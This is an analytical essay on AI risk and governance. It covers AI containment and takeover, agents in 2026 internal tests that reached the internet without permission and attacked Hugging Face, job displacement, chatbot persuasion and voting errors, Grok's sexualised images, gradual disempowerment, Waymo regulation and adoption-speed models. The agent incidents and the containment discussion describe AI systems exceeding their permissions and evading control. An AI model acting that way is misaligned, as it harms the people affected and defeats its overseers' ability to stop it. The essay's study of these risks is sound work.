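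Yampolskiy and Hunt's argument is weakest where it infers that an AI we can't predict can't be controlled. Anyone can switch off the best chess program, even though nobody can predict its moves. They would answer that a superintelligence, unlike a chess program, would plan for the off switch. That is true, but planning may not be enough if the other side has a large advantage. A chess master would lose an even game against the best program but would easily win if the program started with only its king and pawns. An AI with no internet access and little computing power might be at a similar disadvantage, however clever it was.

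The chess comparison is flawed because chess has fixed rules. In the real world, a more capable opponent might find a move nobody knew existed, such as a new kind of software flaw or an argument that persuades a guard. The comparison also assumes that the stronger player has only a king and pawns, but companies give powerful AI access to computers, money and people because that makes it useful.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses RAND's more hopeful idea of strengthening infrastructure until even a superintelligence could not do serious damage through it. If that worked, it would also protect people from a superintelligence that obeyed a dictator or a terrorist, and even open-weight models would no longer threaten humanity's existence. Some defences hold however clever the attacker is, such as a correct mathematical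 proof that a program has no flaw of a certain kind, although such a proof doesn't cover the hardware or the staff. But defenders would have to protect everything that people can't live without, including their own judgement, against an attacker they couldn't test in advance.

Yampolskiy and Hunt haven't proved that containment is impossible, but no existing method deserves much confidence. The disagreement is mostly about who bears the burden of proof. If one failure could be final, the people who want to build such a system should show that they can contain it, and the responses of 2026 are a poor start toward showing this.

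### Warning, defences and recovery

People had plenty of warning in 2026 but ignored or missed much of it. OpenAI saw agents reach the internet without permission six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Defences against another such incident are available and fairly cheap, since most involve restricting what agents can reach, watching them as they work and stopping them when an alarm goes off. Every developer needs these defences in place before it runs a dangerous agent, including during internal tests.

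Recovery was possible every time because the agents had reached few systems and mostly stopped when their runs ended. The incidents of 2026 therefore did far less harm than society can bear. The same is true of future agents of similar ability if somebody can find the computers they run on and turn them off within hours. There is no tested way to remove a capable agent once it has spread widely on machines that its developer doesn't control, and the known last resorts might do as much damage as the agent.

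The key measure is how long it takes to shut down an agent after its first unauthorised action. AISI took up to three days, and OpenAI took 12 days in one case and never intervened in others. Regular drills could show whether developers have cut this time to minutes, which they will need to do before agents learn to keep running on their own.

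## Can work and public life adapt as fast as AI changes them?

A developer may be able to switch off an AI agent that goes wrong, but nobody can switch off a change in the job market or in how people learn about politics. The harm from such changes builds up from millions of separate decisions, such as an employer not replacing a clerk or a voter asking a chatbot where to vote. Most of these decisions are legal, and many are sensible for the person who makes them. There is often no attacker to catch, and because the harm has no clear starting date, people can argue for years about whether it is happening.

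### Has AI put people out of work?

AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add more than 90,000. Unemployment can stay low while hiring is weak because, with an ageing workforce and lower immigration, the economy needs fewer new jobs.

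Counts of the jobs lost to AI differ enormously. IANS's *AI becomes top cause of US job cuts in 2026* (2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 12,742 announced job cuts in 2024, 54,836 in 2025 and 87,714 between January and May 2026, or about 155,000 in total. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers in which about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, which would be roughly 5 million people in a labour force of about 172 million. Neither figure is very reliable, because many employers cut jobs without announcing a reason, some may prefer blaming AI to admitting poor sales, and workers often have to guess why they lost a job. About 9 per cent of the workers surveyed said AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement.

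The evidence of harm is better for people starting their careers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to track employment of workers aged 22 to 25 from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those where AI could help with the most tasks, and grew by about 10 per cent in less exposed occupations. The exposed group is therefore about 19 per cent smaller than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

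It is harder to tell how much of this AI caused. The evidence for AI's role is that the decline is greatest where people hand whole tasks to AI, remains when technology firms are left out, and continued long after interest rates peaked. But the gap shrinks once Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, some of the trends began before AI was in wide use, and national surveys show smaller gaps. In the monthly figures that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes from the same payroll data, employment of young women fell over the past year by 5.4 per cent in the most exposed occupations, but it also fell by 3.6 per cent in the least exposed ones, where AI can do little.

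In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, whether they compared these graduates with those of earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made no difference, which suggests that AI isn't shutting graduates out of work altogether. The two findings are compatible, because a graduate who hoped to become a programmer and works in a shop counts as employed. The harm so far may be that some young people start in worse jobs. That could later hurt employers too, because they need experienced staff and can't get them if nobody trains beginners.

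#### More code, little more software

AI has also changed some work dramatically without changing the results nearly as much. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. With every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, developers recorded 180 per cent more code changes. But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases. Judging by ratings and downloads, total use of newly launched apps did not rise in any of four large marketplaces.

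The likely reason is that people still have to review, combine and release the code. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, so one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two matter equally, output is (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3), where *A* is the code that AI produces, *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling *A* alone raises output by 21 per cent, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 per cent.

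Firms' need for people to check what AI produces protects jobs, but that need could disappear quickly if AI became good enough to check and release its own work. The slow pace of change so far is therefore a poor guide to the next few years.

Many economists worry that work and public life may not adapt as fast as AI changes them. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Anton Korinek, one of its organisers, says in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years. The statement warns of large-scale job losses but also expects major gains in living standards. It calls for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" without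 naming any, and is only four sentences long, according to the Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI’s economic impact* (2026). Economists would probably struggle to agree on more. When the Wall Street Journal asked 16 economists a month earlier, half expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

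### What decides whether a displaced worker recovers

Losing a job can reduce a person's earnings for more than a decade, but some people recover much better than others. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews the research and selects four characteristics that affect how well people recover.

| Characteristic | How it helps | Size of the effect in one study |
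|---|---|---|
| Savings | The worker can pay the bills while looking for a suitable job | Danish households that lost a job cut spending by only 30 per cent of the lost income, and savings did much of the work |
| Transferable skills | More of the jobs on offer use what the worker already knows | Skills that are 10 percentage points more transferable go with 1 to 4 per cent smaller earnings losses |
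| Age | Younger workers retrain, move and change occupation more easily | Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44 |
| Local jobs | There are more employers within reach | Swedish workers in thinly populated areas lost substantially more earnings than those in dense ones |

They combined these characteristics, with equal weights, into an adaptability score for each of 356 occupations. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million work in occupations that score above the median. Web designers and financial analysts, for example, tend to have savings and live near many other employers. But 6.1 million people, or 4.2 per cent of the workforce, work in highly exposed occupations that score in the bottom quarter. Most do clerical work, including 2.5 million general office clerks and 1.7 million secretaries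 and administrative assistants. Their share of the workforce is highest in college towns and state capitals, where universities and governments employ many office staff.

The score describes the average person in an occupation, so it doesn't account for exceptions such as a software developer with no savings. It also relies on studies of past job losses, when displaced workers could usually move into occupations that were still hiring. If AI replaced both clerks and workers in the jobs clerks normally move to, transferable skills would be much less useful.

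The young workers in the payroll data don't fit this pattern well. Occupations such as software development score highly, yet their youngest workers have fared worst. These workers have not had time to save, and many were never displaced, because nobody hired them.

### Do the remedies work?

The surge of Chinese imports into the United States after 1990 is a useful test of adaptation because it destroyed jobs quickly and the government already had a programme for workers who lost them. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to those imports. The programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits but reached few of the people who needed it. Many people adjusted by giving up work. For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker in an area, disability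 payments rose by about $8 a person and payments from the programme by about 23 cents.

Retraining has a mixed record. A 2012 evaluation by the research company Mathematica found that people in a government retraining programme earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year than similar unemployed people outside it. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) used a better comparison for the same programme. Some government investigators approved applications more readily than others, so luck partly decided who got help. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly gain had vanished by the end. Courses designed with employers in a particular industry can do better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) examined randomised trials of four such programmes, which raised earnings by more than a tenth, and by about a third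 in the best case. But those programmes screened their applicants and mostly served people on low incomes, so a 58-year-old clerk might gain less.

Wage insurance has the most encouraging results. It pays people who accept a lower-paid job part of the difference. Under the American scheme, a worker over 50 who had earned $45,000 and took a job at $35,000 would get $5,000 a year for two years. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just old enough to qualify with people slightly too young. Those who qualified were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, and they earned about $18,000 (26 per cent) more over four years. The extra tax they paid and the benefits they didn't claim roughly covered the cost. The scheme works by getting people back to work sooner, so it depends on there being lower-paid jobs for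 them to take.

**Income support** keeps people out of poverty but does little for their later wages. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search longer but did not lead them to better-paid work. Nine more weeks of unemployment benefit raised later wages by 0.5 per cent in Austria, while longer benefits lowered them in Germany. Support can also keep people from giving up their job search. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) cites earlier research in which ten more weeks of benefits cut the share of long-term unemployed Americans who left the labour force each month from 9.3 to about 8.8 per cent.

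Even a good programme for helping displaced workers into new jobs can fail if too many people need it at once. Levy Yeyati models an economy in which AI eventually automates 35 per cent of work tasks, and varies only the speed of adoption. If adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level, displacement peaks at 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year, or about 4.5 million people in the American labour force. If it takes 4.4 years, the peak is 8.75 per cent, or about 15 million people. If the country can help only 2.6 per cent of the workforce into new jobs each year, the faster transition creates a queue. People give up waiting, and the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8 to 26 per cent.

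The faster transition could still be worthwhile, because people would get the benefits of AI sooner. In the model, it is worthwhile if AI eventually adds more than 7.2 per cent to labour productivity. Two OECD scenarios imply gains of about 4 and 9 per cent. If the country could help twice as many people a year, a gain of 3.4 per cent would be enough. These percentages depend on guesses, especially the 35 per cent, but training places are short. In the 2024 programme year, the main federal training scheme trained 37,119 people who had lost their jobs. Most displaced workers find work without it, but that would be harder if millions of others were looking too.

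Severance pay, wage insurance and unemployment benefits also do nothing for the young people whom employers didn't hire, because all three depend on having had a job.

### Persuasion and elections

AI can now change people's minds better than human experts can. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

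Persuading people covertly seems to be much harder than persuading them openly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report an experiment with 3,160 people. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of it. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

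The result should ease the fear that a chatbot company could quietly turn its users against a policy, though a shift of 1 point could matter in a close election if the chatbot had enough users. It also means that a rule requiring AI to reveal its purpose would mainly affect covert persuasion, the weaker method. Open persuasion is limited by people's willingness to talk to the chatbot, since voters, unlike participants in an experiment, haven't agreed to do so and can close the window.

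Ordinary mistakes may be a more immediate problem. In an AP-NORC poll before the American midterm elections of November 2026, 21 per cent of adults said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. A test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, reported by NPR, found that 14 per cent of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Claude was wrong one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four, and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic replied that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web.

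These errors are fairly easy to fix. A company can have its chatbot send people to the official election website, and Microsoft says it has improved Copilot's answers. But voters all need the answers in the same few weeks, so a correction that would be quick for most software comes too late. Someone who misses a deadline because of a wrong answer in October can't vote in November, even if the chatbot has been corrected by then.

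### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are fake images or videos that show real people naked or having sex. They have spread online since late 2017, but the US had no federal law aimed at them until the Take It Down Act of May 2025. The act made it a crime to publish such images without consent. It also gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request. This remedy comes late, because the victim has to find the image first, and other people can copy it in the meantime.

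A much larger wave came before the platforms had to comply. Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator opened an investigation. In mid-January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Weeks later, Reuters reporters still got sexualised images from it in some tests. Britain had passed a law in 2025 against making such images, but brought it into force only in February 2026, after the scandal.

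Adaptation worked best where one company controlled the tool and had a reason to change it. A few days of pressure on the company achieved more than years of asking victims to report images one by one. Such pressure doesn't work on people who make images on their own computers with an open-weight model. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that looks for child sexual abuse material, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. That material was already illegal in Britain, so the increase was not due to a missing law.

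### Gradual disempowerment

So far, adapting has meant making each change less harmful. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could adapt sensibly to every change and still lose control of their societies, even if no AI goes rogue and no person acts maliciously.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and spread ideas.
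2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in one role after another. Competition punishes any company or country that keeps using people where AI does better.
3. As institutions need people less, people lose the power to withhold their work, their taxes or their cooperation. Laws and votes still protect them, but it becomes easier to ignore or weaken those protections.
4. Losses in one area make others worse. Companies that grow rich on AI can influence politics, for example, and a government that lives on their taxes has less reason to listen to everyone else.
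5. Eventually people may be unable to reverse the process, even if most of them want to.

Several of the remedies in this section could be steps along this path. Income support can replace a worker's wages but not the threat to strike, and it makes the worker depend on whoever pays. A voter who uses an AI to filter out persuasive AI messages hands some political judgement to that AI. Some states that live on oil revenue already show how badly a government can treat citizens whose work it doesn't need.

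One reply is that people don't have to be economically useful to be powerful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut pensions. Norway's government earns money from oil and still serves its citizens well. If people own shares in AI companies or vote to tax them, they could live better than they do now and stay in charge. Kulveit's side can answer that pensioners are safe because other people, including officials and soldiers, uphold the laws that protect them. A society in which AI did those jobs too would be new. Norway also had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which is a good reason to strengthen institutions early.

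Another reply is that AI systems that really did what their users wanted would help those users notice the danger and organise against it. This would help a lot if the problem were ignorance, but a company may understand the danger perfectly and still have to replace its staff because its rivals have. AI advisers would also have to help people make and enforce agreements, which the people with the best advisers might not want.

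Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider AI a normal technology, expect that it will spread slowly through the economy and that more and more jobs will consist of supervising it. The software figures support them for now, since human review still limits how much gets released. The central disagreement is whether that will last. If people's contribution to important work stays valuable, institutions will continue to need them, and the argument fails at the second step.

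Nobody has shown that gradual disempowerment is under way. Fewer jobs for young programmers would fit the theory, but also an ordinary technological change in which new kinds of work appear later. Better signs would be a lasting fall in the share of national income that goes to wages, or governments raising most of their revenue from AI companies. Researchers could also count how many official decisions a person still has both the authority and the knowledge to overturn.

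### Warning without a disaster

These harms come with plenty of warning. Payroll figures come out every month, 16 Nobel laureates have called for action, and people argued about deepfakes for years before Congress acted. Companies can correct a chatbot or restrict an image generator in days, but expanding a retraining system takes years. Many people can recover, but a 60-year-old clerk who leaves the labour force often won't return, and people might never regain some of the power they lose through gradual disempowerment.

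Governments may lack the will to act. A cyberattack or an epidemic forces them to respond, but a job that an employer never advertises makes no news. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance, including its wage insurance, close to new applicants in 2022 because members couldn't agree on renewing it. Reopening wage insurance to everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, would cost little while few people needed it. It would also be an easy test of whether governments will prepare for a harm before it becomes a crisis.

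## Would slower deployment help if development goes on?

If a country can help only so many displaced workers a year, it can help a larger share of them when employers adopt AI slowly, even if AI keeps improving just as fast. Slower deployment could also reduce other harms, because it leaves more time to notice problems and fewer people depend on a system when somebody has to switch it off. But it delays the benefits, and people can die when a safer car or a better medical test arrives later.

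Governments can control the deployment of AI more easily than its development, because deployment often happens in a known place, under an existing regulator. A company can train a model without telling anyone, but it needs a safety regulator's permission to let that model fly airliners or diagnose patients. The regulator doesn't need to persuade China to adopt the same rules, because they bind anyone who wants to operate in its jurisdiction, wherever they developed the system. For example, a robotaxi company gains no advantage in California by ignoring the state's rules.

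### Waymo's cars on the freeway

California's rules for driverless cars are a good example of control over deployment. The state approved the current version in April 2026. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a company must test its cars for at least 50,000 miles with a driver on board, and then for at least 50,000 miles without one, before it can apply to deploy them. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* also requires a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the cars are safe. The company must certify that the cars can't drive themselves outside the conditions it has named, such as certain roads.

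More than one regulator oversees robotaxis in California. When Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, got approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to expand into San Diego and Sacramento, it also asked the state's Public Utilities Commission to approve a new passenger safety plan. The DMV can also restrict a fleet without banning it, by limiting its size and where, how fast and in what weather it drives, according to The Robot Report.

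On 11 November 2026, the DMV used its powers to bar Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had driven into a construction closure near Burlingame. Another had apparently tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding that these freeway operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety". Similar incidents in May had led to a restriction and a nationwide pause. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars still drove into construction zones.

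Waymo says nobody was hurt in the latest incidents and no car hit anything. It stopped driverless freeway rides in every city it serves, but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on other streets. The ban will last until the company shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

The safety figures are strongly in Waymo's favour. Over 270 million driverless miles, the company counts 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). An independent study by IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, found a nearly identical 81 per cent reduction in crashes with injuries, and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash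 less often than people*, 2026). The reduction in reportable crashes ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, and the small sample from Austin showed no improvement.

None of this shows that the cars are safe on freeways. Auto Service World says the independent study excluded freeways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them at the time. Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways only in November 2025, so most of its 270 million miles were probably on other roads. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, adds that Waymo keeps changing its software and its cars, so miles driven by earlier versions are an uncertain guide to the safety of the current ones.

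The company and the regulator can both be right. A driverless car will avoid many ordinary crashes because drink and fatigue don't affect it, but it may still fail to recognise a row of cones. The risk also falls on road workers, who get nothing from the ride. A ban limited to freeways was therefore sensible. It does harm if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often there, and the published averages can't show how much.

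The required test miles couldn't have shown in advance how safe the cars were. The IIHS figures imply that human drivers have about four reportable crashes per million miles, so an average human would have about a four in five chance of driving 50,000 miles without one. A clean record over that distance hardly distinguishes an excellent driver from an ordinary one, and it is even weaker evidence about rare situations. The regulator learned about the construction zones because the cars were in service, and it could act because it had the power to stop them.

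Most uses of AI are harder to govern this way. A model that writes letters, gives medical advice and plans holidays has no single regulator, and nobody needs a permit to use a chatbot at work.

### Does adoption slow itself down?

Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption will be slow even without drastic measures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and people deciding to use those products. Each stage can only move so fast. A better model changes little until somebody has built a reliable product around it, and an organisation may then have to retrain its staff and rearrange its work. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, as electricity's did.

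Driverless cars fit this account well. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and the public could first ride without a driver in 2020. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars accounted for about one in every 4,400 miles driven in the four cities that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied. They covered about 50 million miles in that period, but by June 2026 the company's total was more than five times as high.

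Chatbots fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument much less well. Anyone with a phone can start using one without new equipment or a manager's approval. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) quotes a Microsoft estimate that 17.8 per cent of the world's working-age population now uses AI, a share reached in about four years. Use can still be shallow, though, and the programmers who wrote far more code with AI but released only a little more software are evidence for the argument.

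Adoption therefore seems to be slow where mistakes are dangerous or whole organisations have to change, and fast where one person can decide alone. Regulation also causes some of the delay. Waymo would probably have spread faster without permits, so the slow spread of such systems is not a good reason to abolish permits.

Attackers, however, don't have to wait for organisations to adapt. A ransomware gang doesn't need safety approval, and it can profit from a tool that fails nine times out of ten, which a hospital couldn't use. If everyone adopted AI at their own pace, attackers would often be first. A general slowdown in deployment could make this worse by holding back defenders too, which is why Project Glasswing gave defenders a powerful model early.

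### When it pays to wait

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how fast a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful, and conclude that adoption should usually be gradual.

1. Every sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, which improves faster.
2. There is some chance that the new technology has a hidden danger. If so, a disaster will reveal it at an unknown time, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become.
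3. After a disaster, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back, so they go on suffering the damage.
4. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

A sector should switch to the new technology once the gain from it over the coming year exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance of a disaster that year, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the value of everything it would then lose. The least dangerous sectors switch first.

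In their example, people initially see a 20 per cent chance of a hidden danger, which would take 20 years on average to appear. Half the sectors that switch to the new technology can't go back. The damage ranges from one to five times what a sector produces with the new technology. After *t* years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming is 0.2*e*^(−*t*/20) / (0.2*e*^(−*t*/20) + 0.8). The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Their formula then gives the best share of sectors to have switched, for two speeds of improvement.

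| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Share switched if the new technology improves 2.6% a year | Share switched if it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Surprisingly, in the last column the technology that improves faster should spread more slowly after the early years. It would do more damage if it turned out to be harmful. Its benefits also keep growing, so most of them lie far in the future and a few years' delay loses only a small part of the total. This holds for sectors where the possible damage is larger than the benefit. Where the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to switch sooner.

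The 40 and 60 years are rough figures. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20 per cent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and the share of sectors that can't go back is a guess. They also give the distant future a lot of weight, and someone with an illness that AI might cure in ten years would judge the delay differently.

The argument that companies will adopt too fast depends less on these numbers. A company gets the profits from the new technology but bears only part of the damage, so it switches before it should. Companies may also switch in the wrong order, because the most harmful uses can be among the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is disinformation, which can be profitable for a social media platform even when it is disastrous for democracy. In an older case described by Torreggiani and colleagues, factory owners in the age of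 steam argued that rapid innovation made safety rules obsolete, and deadly boiler explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s.

A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage its companies ignore would correct this, but a government would need to know a great deal to set it. One tax rate for every sector would slow adoption without changing which sectors adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a cruder rule, under which low-risk sectors choose freely while high-risk sectors have to wait until the technology has a track record. California has done something similar within one technology, by allowing Waymo's driverless cars on city streets but not on freeways.

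### When people learn only by using it

In the model above, people learn about the danger by waiting, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, drops this assumption and gets very different results.

His model has two periods. A planner chooses how widely people use AI in the first, sees what happens, and then chooses again for the second. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of possible use that the planner allowed. Full use is certain to reveal the harm, one-tenth use has a one in ten chance of revealing it, and without any use the planner learns nothing.

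Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. Both periods count equally. The table gives the best level of use in the first period.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No way to learn | Learning by use, and people can stop later | Learning by use, but people can't undo first-period use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% |

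In the second row, where AI has a 26 per cent chance of being unsafe, the expected damage is 1.04, slightly more than the benefit of 1. A planner who couldn't learn anything would therefore avoid AI. A planner who can learn and later stop should allow full use. Full use loses 0.04 on average in the first period, but there is a 74 per cent chance of finding that AI is safe and gaining 1 in the second, so the expected total is 0.70. If people can't undo what they have started, the planner should allow a little under half of full use.

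The two models differ mainly on whether learning requires use. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it doesn't, because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, and they leave learning through use to future research. Gans calls the kind of learning they assume "lab learning". In both models, the chance to learn is a reason to start more slowly when the technology looks good on balance but people can't undo its adoption.

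Each assumption fits some harms of AI. Before a model is released, a testing institute can find out whether it breaks into networks, so waiting for tests makes sense for that harm. No laboratory could have measured how chatbots would affect the hiring of young programmers, because the effect depends on how thousands of employers respond. Waymo's trouble with construction zones falls between these two cases. A company can build a fake closure on a test track, but somebody first has to think of a kind of closure that will confuse the car.

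Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax because a regulator can't see how risky developers believe their product to be. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, Gans also favours small experiments and wants changes that make it easier to stop using AI. For example, a hospital can switch off an AI system more easily if its staff stay in practice at working without it.

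### What a small start is worth

A simple calculation shows when a small start is better than full use. Suppose full use of an AI system yields a benefit of 1 a year for ten years. There is a 10 per cent chance that the first year reveals a harm, after which people stop using the system. At full scale, the harm is *D*.

Full use from the start gives a 90 per cent chance of getting all 10 and a 10 per cent chance of getting 1 − *D*. The average is 9.1 − 0.1*D*.

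Now suppose people use the system at one-tenth scale in the first year, which divides both the benefit and the harm by ten. If no harm appears, they get 0.1 in the first year and 9 over the next nine years, for a total of 9.1. If harm appears, they stop after the first year with 0.1 − 0.1*D*. The average is 8.2 − 0.01*D*.

The small start gives up 0.9 of a year's benefits and avoids 0.09*D* in expected harm, so it is better when *D* is greater than 10, meaning that the harm outweighs ten years of the system's benefits. Many faults in ordinary software do far less harm than that, but a system that might help cause an epidemic could easily do more.

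This assumes that the small trial is as likely to reveal the harm as full use would be. If the trial might not reveal it, people may expand the system in the second year and suffer the full damage then, on top of the damage from the trial. *D* must then be larger for the small start to be worthwhile.

| Chance that the small trial reveals the harm | The small start is better when *D* exceeds |
|---|---|
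| 100% | 10 |
| 50% | 21 |
| 20% | 82 |
| 10% | It never is |

The last row uses Gans's assumption that one-tenth of the use gives one-tenth of the chance of discovering the harm. Under that assumption, a small start postpones the harm but leaves the expected damage unchanged. So a trial should expose few people but yield a lot of information. We would learn more from sending ten cars through every kind of road work than from sending a hundred along the same quiet street.

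Shorter trials help too. If one month at small scale revealed the harm as reliably as a year, starting small would be better once *D* exceeded ten months of benefits instead of ten years. A good, quick test is therefore far more useful than a long delay without specific tests.

### Releasing models early so that society can learn

AI companies have used an argument like Gans's to defend early public release. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, so that it and others could watch for misuse before the next size came out. It has since argued that frequent releases of slightly better models give people and governments time to adjust, whereas years of secret work would end in one enormous jump.

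There are good reasons to deploy AI widely. Millions of users find faults that a few hundred testers miss. Outsiders discovered that chatbots gave wrong answers about voting because they could use them, and economists can measure the effect on jobs only because employers have the tools. A legislator who has used a model also has a better idea of what needs regulating than one who has only read a company's description of it.

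But a release teaches people something only if they have time to study it before the next one. For example, the results of the laboratory trial with beginners in biology came out after much better models had appeared. Users notice a rude or useless answer immediately, but they are much slower to notice a harm that builds up over years, such as students never learning to write.

Early release also lets attackers learn what a model can do and lets rivals copy some of it. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall weights it has published. A cautious company would therefore start with selected testers and defenders, then move on to customers whose use it can monitor, and publish the weights last, if at all. Each step should wait for evidence from the previous one, because a fixed schedule would only delay the harm from any problems the company had missed.

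### Models that only the company uses

The main objection to holding models back is that it leaves the strongest ones in use only inside the companies that made them. Employees can still use these models to write code, run experiments and build their successors. If a rule slowed only public release, development could continue at the same speed while outsiders knew less about it.

Slower deployment might even speed up development, because a company with fewer customers to serve has more chips free for research. But it also earns less money to buy new chips, and investors may be less patient with a company that has nothing to sell. A short delay probably frees more computing power than the lost revenue would have bought, but a long delay could well leave the company with less computing power for research.

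Internal use is also dangerous in itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test, so the safeguards on OpenAI's public products did not stop them. Torreggiani and colleagues cite a United Nations panel of scientists that called the incident one of "the clearest real-world warnings yet" that people could lose control of AI. They add that, by the companies' own accounts, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google have also broken into outside systems during security tests. Slower public release would not have prevented any of these incidents.

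I think the objection is right about rules that apply only to public release, but not about slower deployment in general. A company that lets a model run its experiments has deployed it, even if no customer ever sees it. The same precautions make sense there, such as starting with a few tasks, limiting what the model can access, and expanding its use only after people have checked the results. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research is a small example.

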